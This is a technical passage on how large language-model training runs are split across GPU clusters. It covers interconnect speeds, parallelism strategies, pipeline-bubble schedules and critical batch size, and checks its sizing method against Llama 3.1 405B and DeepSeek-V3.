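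Developers can also run the exchanges at the same time as the arithmetic. Nvidia's engineers interleaved the forward pass of one portion of the batch with the backward pass of another, so that the chips could calculate for one while sending data for the other. In DeepSeek-V3 training on H100s, this cut the time spent waiting for the exchanges from 30–40% of each step to under 5%. But the communication software occupied part of each GPU and made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. Even so, slow links between servers slow down a skilled developer of sparse models much less than you would expect from the raw transfer times.

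### How many chips the fastest links can join

For years, the scale-up domain of most Nvidia systems was a server with eight GPUs. Nvidia's NVL72 systems join 72 GPUs in one rack, and other companies build still larger domains. Chipmakers often advertise the speed of these links as the sum of both directions, but give network speeds in one direction and in bits rather than bytes. An H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink is therefore 450 GB/s each way, which is nine times the speed of its 50 GB/s network port, not eighteen times. The table's figures are approximate and based on what the makers advertise.

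| Scale-up domain | Chips | Speed per chip, one-way | Speed per chip, two-way | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 8 | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 0.64 TB |
| Nvidia B300 server | 8 | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 2.3 TB |
| Amazon Trainium2 UltraServer | 64 | 640 GB/s | 1,280 GB/s | 6 TB |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 20 TB |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 3,600 GB/s | 20.7 TB |
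| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 390 GB/s | 780 GB/s | 49 TB |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod | 9,216 | 600 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | 1,770 TB |

The speeds are not fully comparable. In an Nvidia rack, switches connect every pair of GPUs directly. Google's and Amazon's chips connect to their neighbours in a grid, so data for a distant chip passes through other chips and uses some of their bandwidth. A TPU pod is very well suited to a ring all-reduce, in which chips exchange data only with their neighbours, but less suited to an all-to-all exchange across thousands of chips.

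The type of chip doesn't determine the size of the domain either. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster of B300 GPUs in servers of eight. The GB300 NVL72 uses the same GPU with the same link speed, but connects 72 of them. The paper warns against comparing results from the two systems directly, because a group of 9 to 72 GPUs can stay on NVLink in the NVL72 but has to use the network in the cluster of eight-GPU servers.

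The Rubin generation doubles the speed of both kinds of link. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), bandwidth per GPU rises from 1.8 to 3.6 TB/s inside the rack and from 800 Gbit/s to 1.6 Tbit/s between racks. NVLink is therefore still nine times as fast as the network, as it was on the H100. Sul and colleagues put the gain inside the rack at 1.67 times, which doesn't match Nvidia's published figures. Either way, the links are improving more slowly than arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which Sul and colleagues say is 3.5 times faster. Communication will therefore take up a larger share of the time unless software or model designs change.

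Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* repeats Nvidia's claim that the new rack can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter of the GPUs the previous generation needed. It also reports a 3.5-fold increase in training speed per GPU, using 4-bit numbers. That increase alone would account for most of the claimed reduction in GPUs, so the claim is weak evidence for the value of faster links.

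### What larger domains make possible

An eight-GPU H100 server can hold only a tenth of the dense example's weights, gradients and optimiser state. One GB300 rack can hold all 6.5 TB three times over. It can also hold the 16 TB of the sparse example, with about 4 TB left for activations. The developer could split that model within one rack and use the network only to average gradients with other racks.

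One rack would still be far too slow. Nvidia reports 1,233 trillion FLOP per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s. At that speed, the rack's 72 GPUs would need about 3.2 years to perform the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the sparse example.

Larger domains help expert parallelism most, because a 64-way group no longer has to cross the network. But the software must keep the group inside one domain. When Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, the software for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, could spread expert groups over several racks without warning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that keeping each group inside one rack raised throughput by 20%.

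Sul and colleagues found that software written for small servers often performed poorly on NVL72 racks. In nearly half of their tests, a simple implementation built from standard tools beat every specialised alternative. They wrote new software that moved tokens in smaller portions and let the GPUs manage the exchange without waiting for the main processors. It raised training throughput on 512 GPUs by 41% without changing the hardware. Two developers with identical racks may therefore get quite different results.

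Attention and experts also benefit from different splits, because tensor parallelism suits attention's large matrices while experts work better whole. Older software tied the two layouts together. In an example from Nvidia's technical report, a 256-GPU layout allowed only eight-way expert parallelism. Separating the layouts let engineers spread the experts across 64 GPUs without changing how they split attention.

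### When the pieces become too small

Tensor parallelism has a limit even on excellent links. Doubling the number of chips halves each chip's arithmetic, but in each all-reduce, every chip still has to send almost twice the size of the data being combined.

If a developer splits the dense example 16 ways across two H100 servers, the chips can first add up results within each server. Each chip then needs to exchange only an eighth of the data with its counterpart in the other server, so it sends 17 GB over the network. But the transfers now take at least 0.9 seconds in total, up from 0.5, while the computing time falls from about 6 seconds to 3. Communication grows from about 8% of the computing time to 28%, even if the network has no other traffic.

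A 64-way split inside a GB300 rack would fare worse. If each GPU sustained 1,000 trillion FLOP per second, the arithmetic for one text would take 0.31 seconds and the transfers 0.30. The GPUs would spend about half their time waiting, even though their links are twice as fast as the H100's. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that, for large groups, cutting each matrix along both its rows and its columns works better. Quadrupling the number of chips then halves the traffic per chip, but it also cuts the arithmetic per chip to a quarter, so communication still grows relative to arithmetic.

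Small pieces also waste time within the chip. Multiplying two matrices with dimensions *M* × *K* and *K* × *N* takes *MKN* multiplications, each followed by an addition, and moves *MK* + *KN* + *MN* numbers to or from high-bandwidth memory. Dividing one by the other gives:

Multiplications per number moved = 1 ÷ (1/*M* + 1/*K* + 1/*N*)

An H100 needs to perform about 300 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that if all three dimensions of a matrix multiplication are equal, each must be about 900. If two are very large, the smallest can be little more than 300. The dense example's feed-forward matrices are still 6,656 wide after an eight-way split, well above these minimums.

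Experts are much narrower. Kimi K2.7 Code's experts are 2,048 wide, so an eight-way split would leave each chip with a slice 256 wide. With 2,700 tokens per expert, which is reasonable for a 64-GPU group, the chip would do about 230 multiplications per number moved and could reach at most three-quarters of its peak speed. The experts of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B are only 1,024 wide, and the same split would limit the chip to about 40%. Whole experts in either model would easily exceed the 300 multiplications per number moved that peak speed requires, which is why developers of sparse models distribute whole experts across chips instead of splitting them.

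Sparse models lose some efficiency. Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took up about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama model but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the rest of DeepSeek-V3's time went to sorting tokens, moving data and starting many small operations.

Even a 64-way split would use only 64 of the 12,300 H100s that the dense example needs to finish in 90 days. To use the rest, the developer has to give them different layers or different text, which requires the chips to communicate far less often.

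## Splitting the model into stages and the data into copies

Meta's run used tensor parallelism only within groups of eight of its 16,384 GPUs. Pipeline parallelism joined 16 of these groups into one copy of the model, and data parallelism ran 128 copies side by side. Pipeline and data parallelism can both leave chips waiting for each other, and how long they wait depends largely on how many texts the developer can put into one batch.

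### Filling a pipeline

In pipeline parallelism, each stage is a chip or group of chips that holds some of the model's layers. A stage receives activations from the stage before it, runs its own layers and passes the results on. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the idle share as 1 − 1/*p* for *p* stages, so each chip in a 16-stage pipeline would be idle 94% of the time.

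*GPipe* (2018) describes a software library that cuts the batch into micro-batches. When stage 1 finishes the first micro-batch, it passes the results to stage 2 and starts on the second, so several stages work at once. The chips add up the gradients over all the micro-batches and update the weights only at the end, so the update is the same as if the batch had not been split.

The pipeline still takes time to fill and drain, and engineers call the resulting idle time the pipeline bubble. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, work out its size. The last stage waits for *p* − 1 forward passes before its first micro-batch arrives. At the end of the step, it waits for another *p* − 1 backward passes while gradients travel back to stage 1. In between, it does useful work on *m* micro-batches. The other stages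 wait at different moments but for the same total time, so:

Bubble as a fraction of useful time = (*p* − 1) ÷ *m*

Idle share of total time = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

It's easy to confuse the bubble's length relative to useful work with the share of time the chips are idle. With 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, the bubble lasts 94% as long as the useful work, so the chips are idle 48% of the time. With 64 micro-batches, the figures are 23% and 19%.

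### Better schedules, and their memory costs

GPipe runs all the forward passes before any backward pass, so each stage must store its activations for all *m* micro-batches. In the dense example, the activations for one 8,192-token text take about 575 GB, or 4.5 GB per GPU if divided evenly among a copy's 128 GPUs. With 64 micro-batches of one text each, each GPU would need 288 GB for activations. GPipe reduces this requirement by recomputing activations during the backward pass instead of storing them all.

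The one-forward-one-backward schedule, or 1F1B, needs less memory and leaves the bubble the same size. After a short start-up, each stage alternates between a forward pass for one micro-batch and a backward pass for an earlier one, whose activations it can then delete. No stage holds activations for more than *p* micro-batches, which comes to 72 GB per GPU in the dense example.

This schedule comes from PipeDream, a system that also let stages start the next batch without draining the pipeline. That removes the bubble, but other updates may change the weights before a gradient is applied to them. *Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that gradients become more out of date as the number of stages grows. *BSIPipe* (2026) reports that language model training mostly uses schedules that accept the bubble and drain the pipeline before every update.

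Narayanan and colleagues shrank the bubble by giving each stage *v* short blocks of layers, called chunks, from different parts of the model. A micro-batch passes through the row of chips *v* times, once for each chunk. Each visit to a chip takes 1/*v* as long, so the last stage starts work sooner and the bubble falls to (*p* − 1) ÷ (*v* × *m*) of useful time. But the stages have to send each other *v* times as much data. This interleaved schedule raised throughput by 10% or more in their tests, with a smaller gain for large batches, whose bubbles were already small.

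*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use the idle time. The backward pass calculates two gradients for each layer, one for its inputs and one for its weights, and the previous stage needs only the inputs' gradient. A chip can therefore send that first and calculate the weights' gradient later, when it would otherwise be idle. The paper's ZB-H1 schedule cuts the bubble to a third without raising peak memory. ZB-H2 removes the bubble by starting more micro-batches early, but it needs nearly twice the activation memory and at least 2*p* − 1 micro-batches.

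Removing the bubble completely also required changing the weight update. The stages normally compare results before an update, for example to check that the gradients as a whole are not too large. Waiting for that comparison would bring back some idle time. In the new method, each stage updates its weights immediately using partial information, and the stages undo the update in the rare cases where the full check fails.

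The table applies these results to a 16-stage pipeline, assuming that the forward pass and each half of the backward pass take the same time. The last column uses the dense example's activations with 64 micro-batches.

| Schedule | Idle time, *m* = 16 | Idle time, *m* = 64 | Micro-batches held at peak | Activations per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPipe | 48% | 19% | *m* | 288 GB |
| 1F1B | 48% | 19% | *p* | 72 GB |
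| Interleaved 1F1B, 8 chunks | 10% | 3% | Somewhat more than *p* | Over 72 GB |
| ZB-H1 | 24% | 7% | *p* | 72 GB |
| ZB-H2 | Needs *m* of at least 31 | 0% | 2*p* − 1 | 139 GB |

The formula agrees well with measurements. Qi and colleagues trained a 28.3-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, one per stage. With 96 micro-batches, the formula predicts 24% idle time for plain 1F1B, which ran 23% slower than a schedule with almost no bubble. With 256 micro-batches, the formula predicts 11% idle time, and plain 1F1B ran 12% slower. In the 96-micro-batch test, the nearly bubble-free schedule used 74 GB of memory per GPU, compared with 43 GB for plain 1F1B and 58 GB for the interleaved version.

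Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the extra memory of ZB-H2 negligible in large clusters, where memory is abundant. That's too optimistic for the dense example on H100s, because adding copies of the model doesn't reduce the activations each GPU must hold, and 139 GB won't fit in an H100's 80 GB. Full recomputation would make the activations fit but increase the arithmetic by a third, which is more than the interleaved schedule loses to its bubble.

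### What developers use

Most current schedules are versions of 1F1B. *HelixPipe* (2025) calls it the most commonly adopted form of pipeline parallelism, and BSIPipe describes it as the foundation for newer schedules. Meta used the interleaved version, in which each GPU group holds several short chunks of layers instead of one long one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta removed one layer each from the first and last chunks, leaving only the embedding (which turns tokens into vectors) in the first and only the output calculation in the last. This implies that a chunk normally held one layer, and so each group held eight chunks. With 16 micro-batches, the bubble would then take up 10% of the run instead of 48%.

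DeepSeek uses a schedule called DualPipe, which runs two pipelines in opposite directions over the same chips so that forward work in one overlaps with backward work in the other (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). BSIPipe notes that schedules with opposing pipelines double the memory needed for parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an adjusted DualPipe for a model whose new connections between layers increase the traffic between stages. This change and other savings kept the extra time for these connections to 6.7% of a pipeline stage.

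Some newer schedules mainly try to balance the stages. The bubble formula assumes that all stages take equally long, but the first and last often have extra work. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a V-shaped pipeline for a multimodal model, in which the same chip runs the first and last stages. *KV-Pipe* (2026) reports that balancing the work raised utilisation by a further 6–7% after a better schedule had reduced the bubble. That comparison ran only on Nvidia GPUs, because the software for Huawei's Ascend 910B supported only standard 1F1B. Developers using less common chips may therefore lose time to bubbles that others can avoid, however fast their chips are.

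### Averaging the gradients

In the dense example, each of the 128 copies adds up the gradients from its own 16 texts. The copies need to average these sums only once per step, after the last micro-batch.

Each GPU exchanges gradients only for the part of the model it holds, which is 405 billion ÷ 128, or about 3.2 billion parameters. In an all-reduce, each GPU sends about two numbers per parameter, or about 25 GB at 4 bytes per number, and receives as much. Meta divided the optimiser state among the copies, so the second half of its exchange carried updated weights instead of gradients. If the weights were 16-bit numbers, the total was nearer 19 GB.

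A step of 16 million tokens took about 6 seconds. The table compares this with how long each type of traffic in Meta's layout would take if it all used the same link. The pipeline figures assume that the eight GPUs in a group each send an eighth of the activations, a saving that Narayanan and colleagues introduced.

| Traffic in the dense example | Sent per GPU per step | At 50 GB/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
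|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 237 GB | 4.7 seconds | 32 minutes |
| Gradient averaging, 32-bit | 25 GB | 0.5 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Pipeline, 8 chunks per stage | 8.6 GB | 0.2 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Pipeline, 1 chunk per stage | 1.1 GB | 0.02 seconds | 9 seconds |

An ordinary data-centre network can therefore connect the stages and the copies, while tensor parallelism needs NVLink. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) likewise finds that pipelines need the least communication of the methods it compares. Averaging the gradients across the copies over a 1 Gbit/s connection would take more than 30 times as long as the rest of the step.

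The amount of gradient traffic doesn't depend on how much text a copy processes. A developer can therefore make slower links tolerable by giving each copy more text per step. Setting the exchange time equal to the computing time gives the smallest useful amount:

Tokens per copy per step = (8 ÷ 6) × (chip speed ÷ link speed) × (total ÷ active parameters)

The 8 is the number of bytes each chip sends per parameter, and the 6 is the FLOP per active parameter and token. Chip speed is the FLOP per second achieved in practice, and link speed is in bytes per second. At 400 trillion FLOP per second and 50 GB/s, a dense model needs about 11,000 tokens per copy. Meta's copies had 131,000 each, well above that. The sparse example has 20 times as many total parameters as active ones, so it would need over 200,000 tokens per copy.

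At 1 Gbit/s, the dense example would need 4.3 million tokens per copy, so a batch of 16 million tokens could be split among only about four such copies, or 512 GPUs. Each step would still take 200 seconds with more GPUs. With batches of 16 million tokens throughout, the run would take about six years on either 512 or 16,384 GPUs, unless the copies averaged their gradients less often.

### Hiding the exchange

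The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the gradients for the last layers are ready while the chip is still working on earlier ones. As Qi and colleagues explain, software can send one layer's gradients while the chip calculates those of the layer before it. Engineers call communication exposed when it doesn't overlap with arithmetic.

When a chip adds up gradients over 16 texts, the totals become final only during the last text's backward pass. In the dense example, that pass takes about a quarter of a second, roughly as long as summing the gradients over a 50 GB/s link, so the two can largely overlap. The other half of the exchange can overlap with the start of the next step. In a well-organised run, the half-second of traffic might therefore add very little time to each step.

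*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports that overlapping communication with arithmetic can slow the arithmetic by more time than the overlap saves. Developers can also send less data. DeepSeek's engineers halved the traffic for their experts' gradients by sending them as 16-bit numbers. In a ring, each chip would add to these rounded numbers in turn and the errors would build up, so the engineers had each chip collect all the contributions and add them in 32 bits.

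Full sharding divides the weights as well, so the chips may have to collect them again for every micro-batch. This can undo the advantage of exchanging data only once per step. The Allen Institute for AI used full sharding for its dense Olmo models. When its engineers tried it on sparse models, adding experts slowed training, even though the useful work per token barely changed. They switched to keeping each chip's share of the model in place and exchanging gradients once per step.

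Narayanan and colleagues found that full sharding can scale badly when developers use it alone. They trained a model of 175 billion parameters with a fixed batch of 1,536 texts. With full sharding alone, training on 300 billion tokens would have taken 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 GPUs. With tensor and pipeline parallelism inside each copy, the same doubling of GPUs would have cut the time from 43 days to 23.

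### More copies leave less work for each pipeline

Pipelines work best with many micro-batches, but every additional copy of the model takes texts away from the others. The number of micro-batches in each pipeline is:

*m* = texts in the batch ÷ (copies × texts per micro-batch)

Meta's batch of 16 million tokens contained 2,048 texts. Each of the 128 copies processed 16 of them, in 16 micro-batches of one text. The table shows the effect of changing the number of copies while keeping the same batch and 16-stage pipeline.

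| Copies | GPUs | Micro-batches per pipeline | Idle time, 1F1B | Idle time, 8 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,096 | 64 | 19% | 3% |
| 64 | 8,192 | 32 | 32% | 6% |
| 128 | 16,384 | 16 | 48% | 10% |
| 256 | 32,768 | 8 | 65% | 19% |
| 512 | 65,536 | 4 | 79% | 32% |

This probably explains most of the speed that each GPU lost when Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs. The larger bubble should have cut each GPU's speed by about 5%, and the measured speed fell by 7%, from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second. With plain 1F1B, the formula predicts a fall of 24%.

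The last two rows need a schedule that can run with fewer micro-batches than stages. The interleaved schedule of Narayanan and colleagues requires *m* to be a multiple of *p*, a restriction Meta's engineers removed. The developer could also use shorter pipelines. But with 8 stages and 256 copies on the same 16,384 GPUs, each pipeline would have only 8 micro-batches, and plain 1F1B would still leave the GPUs idle 47% of the time.

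Longer texts make the shortage worse, because a batch with the same number of tokens contains fewer texts. When Meta moved to texts of 131,072 tokens, its batch contained only 128. It divided each text among 16 GPUs and cut the number of model copies from 128 to 8 so that each pipeline still had 16 micro-batches, but utilisation fell to 38%.

### How large a batch can be

The obvious remedy is a larger batch, which gives every pipeline more work and makes gradient exchanges less frequent for the same amount of text. But there is a limit to how much a larger batch helps the model learn. A gradient from a few texts is a noisy estimate of the best direction for the update. More texts make it more precise, until further precision hardly improves the update. The critical batch size is roughly where this starts to happen. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier work at OpenAI:

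Progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

Doubling a batch that is a tenth of the critical size gives 83% more progress per step, so the run needs only slightly more tokens in total. Doubling a batch that is already at the critical size gives only a third more progress per step for twice the arithmetic. The extra chips shorten the run somewhat, but much of their computation is wasted.

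Recent measurements suggest that the critical batch size depends mainly on how much text the developer trains on. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes a fit by Zhang and colleagues (2024):

Critical batch size, in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

Training on ten times as much text raises the critical batch size about threefold. Zhang and colleagues saw little change when they varied model size and kept the amount of text fixed. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites a separate 2025 study that also attributes most of the growth to the number of training tokens.

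The fit gives a batch size of about 36 million tokens for the dense example, more than twice Meta's final batch. Epoch AI quotes the same law with a coefficient of 17.75, which gives 28 million. For the sparse example, which trains on 30 trillion tokens, the two versions give 49 million and 38 million. These are long extrapolations, since the fit comes from a model with 302 million parameters. If the dense estimates are right, Meta could have trained on about 27,000 to 36,000 GPUs with 16 micro-batches per pipeline and no larger pipeline bubble.

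A test at a smaller scale agrees reasonably well with the law. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes training a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with different batch sizes. The law gives a critical size of 1.2 million tokens for this setup. The best prediction error differed by less than 0.001 for batches between 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by at most 0.004 at 2 million. The paper concludes that all of these batches were below the critical size, so the law's estimate may be slightly low. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes applying the law more cautiously, with batches at least 20% below its estimate.

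The critical size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that it starts close to zero, rises quickly and then levels off, in models of both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers started with small batches and enlarged them during training, and the smaller model reached a slightly better result than the original run in 43% fewer steps. Meta also enlarged its batches, first after 252 million tokens and again after 2.87 trillion, though it gave stability as the reason for starting small. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that developers haven't disclosed the principles behind such schedules. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how close the largest runs are to the limit.

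The critical batch size limits how much an actor with thousands of chips can shorten the run by adding more. For an actor with slow links, it also limits how much text each copy of the model can process between exchanges. Better network hardware would not raise either limit.

### Finding the cause of lost time

Engineers look for wasted time in a profile, a timeline of what each chip was doing. Pipeline bubbles appear as regular gaps around the start and end of every step, at slightly different times in each stage. *FreeRide* (2024) describes them as repeated periods in which little of the GPU is busy. Adding micro-batches makes the gaps a smaller share of the step. If one stage is always busy while the others pause after every micro-batch, the work is divided unevenly, and engineers can fix this by moving some of the busy stage's layers to the others.

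During exposed communication, the network is busy while the arithmetic units are idle. Exposed gradient averaging causes one long idle period per step, usually at the end, while slow tensor parallelism causes short ones inside every layer. A faster link would shorten both.

A straggler, meaning a chip that works but is slower than the rest, is harder to identify. The other chips finish their work first and wait for it in the exchange, so their timelines show very long communication even though little data is moving. Meta's engineers found that stragglers often looked like slow communication, so they designed their tools to pick out the most suspicious exchanges. They could usually find the slow chip by checking a few of these. Without such a check, a developer could easily blame the network and pay for faster links that wouldn't help.

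## Sizing the cluster and checking the estimate against real runs

Memory, link speed, pipeline bubbles and batch size all limit how a developer can lay out a run, and a choice about one affects the others. An analyst who knows the model's size, the amount of training text and the type of chip can still find a plausible layout by making the choices in a fixed order, starting with the work that needs the fastest links.

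### The layout procedure

1. Split each layer inside the scale-up domain. For a dense model this usually means eight-way tensor parallelism, and for a sparse model it means putting whole experts on different chips.
2. Add pipeline stages until one copy of the model fits in memory.
3. Add copies until the run meets its deadline, using a first guess at utilisation.
4. Check the batch. Each pipeline needs enough micro-batches, each copy needs enough text to cover the time spent averaging gradients, and the whole batch should stay below the critical size.
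5. Estimate utilisation from the layout and from similar runs. If it differs from the first guess, go back to step 3.

If the copies share the optimiser state, the memory needed in step 2 is:

Memory per chip = 4 × total parameters ÷ chips per copy + 12 × total parameters ÷ all chips + activations

Longer pipelines reduce the first term but not the activations. With the common 1F1B schedule, doubling the number of stages halves the layers on each chip but doubles the micro-batches whose activations the first stage must hold.

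Meta's engineers ordered their layout the same way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the network has one-seventh as much capacity between pods as inside them. A 128-GPU copy of the model fits inside a 3,072-GPU pod, so with careful placement only the gradient averaging has to use the lower-capacity links between pods.

A poor layout can waste a lot of a cluster's computing capacity. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports tests of a 30-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 A100 GPUs. Utilisation ranged from 47% to 62%, and seven of the listed layouts ran out of memory. The best layout used four pipeline stages and no tensor parallelism, while the worst also split every layer four ways. Developers should therefore split layers no further than necessary.

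### The sparse example

The sparse example has 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose a developer has servers of eight chips, each with 192 GB of memory and a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly equivalent to an Nvidia B200.

The eight chips in a server share the experts, so the exchanges between experts stay on NVLink. At 4 bytes per parameter, the weights and gradients need 4 TB. On one server, that would be 500 GB per chip, which is far too much. Spreading the layers over eight servers reduces this to 63 GB. Each chip's share of the optimiser state adds 8 GB, leaving about 120 GB for activations. One copy of the model therefore uses 64 chips.

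At 35% utilisation and with a deadline of 90 days, the number of chips is:

9 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.78 million seconds) ≈ 1,470

That is 23 copies, or 1,472 chips. The number of chips depends heavily on utilisation. The developer would need about 2,060 at 25% utilisation and about 1,140 at 45%.

The chips in a server work on different texts, so the cluster runs 184 pipelines in parallel. A batch of 16 million tokens, like Meta's, gives each pipeline only 11 micro-batches, and plain 1F1B would leave the chips idle 39% of the time. The developer could double the batch to 33 million tokens and stay below the estimated critical size of 38–49 million. If it also gives each stage four short chunks of layers, idle time falls to about 7%. Each copy of the model would then process 1.5 million tokens per step, well above the 420,000 or so it needs to cover the time spent averaging gradients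 at 50 GB/s.

A developer with 72-GPU racks could avoid the pipeline. If 64 GPUs in each rack share the experts, a whole copy of the model fits in one rack and leaves the same 120 GB free on each chip. The number of chips is the same, but there is no pipeline bubble, so the developer could keep the smaller batch.

### A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates in September 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in July 2026. Epoch AI also estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year. Larger runs have probably taken place without enough public information for an estimate. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an informal, unconfirmed guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026.

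With the same chips, utilisation and deadline as before, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 82,000 chips, and very few organisations have a cluster that large. The guessed 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 212,000 chips.

The layout depends on the model. A dense model with the same ratio of training tokens to parameters as Llama 3.1 405B would have about 1.5 trillion parameters and train on 57 trillion tokens. Splitting each layer across eight chips and using 20 pipeline stages would put each copy of the model on 160 chips, so the cluster would hold 512 copies. If each copy processed 16 texts of 8,192 tokens per step, the batch would be 67 million tokens. For a run of this length, the two versions of the critical-batch law used earlier give critical batch sizes of 52 million and 67 million tokens. The run is therefore feasible, but it has little room to use more chips by adding copies. Activations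 would also be larger than in Meta's run, so chips with 192 GB of memory would probably have to recompute some of them.

### Checking the method against Llama 3.1 405B

For the dense example, the procedure leads to the layout Meta used. Tensor parallelism takes up the eight GPUs in a server. The activations need about 72 GB per GPU regardless of pipeline length. Meta also divided the gradients among the copies, so the main remaining item is the weights, which take 13 GB per GPU with eight pipeline stages and 6 GB with 16. Going from eight stages to 16 therefore brings the total just below the H100's 80 GB. The estimate leaves almost no working space, which is consistent with Meta's account of having to free memory early.

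*MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for machine-learning hardware, provides an independent check. Given the model and 16,384 H100s, its search also produced a layout with eight-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 128 copies of the model. The one difference the paper mentions, that Meta also divided each text among 16 GPUs, applies only to the long-text stage, so the tool's layout matches the main training stage exactly. Its estimate of training speed is weaker evidence, because the developers supplied an efficiency of 42%, which is within the range Meta had measured.

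The estimated running time is also about right. Meta's GPUs reached 41% utilisation in the main stage, and the run made useful progress more than 90% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 37%, which predicts 73 days on 16,384 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 72. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes a total of 30.84 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 78 days on the full cluster. Average utilisation over those hours would be 35%. Using the 41% figure alone would have underestimated the time.

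Much of the difference comes from failures. During a 54-day period, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. About 78% of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and GPU problems alone accounted for 59%. Software handled nearly all the recoveries, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

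Since at most 10% of the time was lost, each interruption lost no more than about 17 minutes on average. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 82,000 chips would stop every 37 minutes. Losing 17 minutes each time would waste almost half the run, so developers with clusters this large need more reliable hardware or much faster recovery than Meta had in 2024.

### How DeepSeek trained on chips with slower links

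DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test because its developers trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower NVLink connections between GPUs to comply with US export rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts the run at 56 days, on about an eighth as many GPUs as Meta used.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives NVLink's speed as 160 GB/s, compared with the 450 GB/s that Nvidia advertises for the H100. But *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes DeepSeek's H800 clusters as having 400 Gbit/s connections between servers, the same speed as Meta's.

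DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism, which would have relied most on the slower NVLink. They divided the layers into 16 stages and spread the experts in each stage over 64 GPUs, so one full set of experts took 1,024 GPUs and the cluster held two sets. Each GPU's share was only about 0.7 billion expert parameters, doubled because the DualPipe schedule keeps two copies. The engineers also stored some activations in 8 bits and recomputed others that took little arithmetic. Together, these savings made it unnecessary to split individual layers with tensor parallelism.

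The drawback was heavy traffic between servers, because each group of 64 GPUs spanned eight of them. Exchanging data between experts took about as long as the arithmetic, so without further measures the GPUs would have been idle about half the time.

One remedy was the limit of four servers per token. NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as the network, so it could pass a token on to an average of 3.2 experts per server without adding delay. Four servers could therefore have supplied up to 13 experts per token with the same network traffic. The model used only eight, so even the slower NVLink had capacity to spare for this task.

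The engineers also used DualPipe to overlap the exchanges with arithmetic. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the technical report's formula gives a bubble lasting at most 14 forward passes for 16 stages. The bubble would last 45 forward passes with plain 1F1B, but only 15 with a schedule that is simpler than DualPipe and delays the weight gradients. DualPipe's main advantage over that simpler schedule is therefore that it overlaps communication with arithmetic.

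DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 chip for communication and wrote low-level code to keep this work from slowing the rest. Less skilled engineers would probably have got much less out of the same chips.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Up to 16,384 H100s | 2,048 H800s |
| Division within layers | 8-way tensor | 64-way expert |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 16 |
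| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Average speed per chip | 341 trillion FLOP/s | 343 trillion FLOP/s |
| Share of 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% |

DeepSeek's figure in the table covers only pre-training. Post-training and extending the model to handle longer texts brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours. Neither number includes earlier research and test runs.

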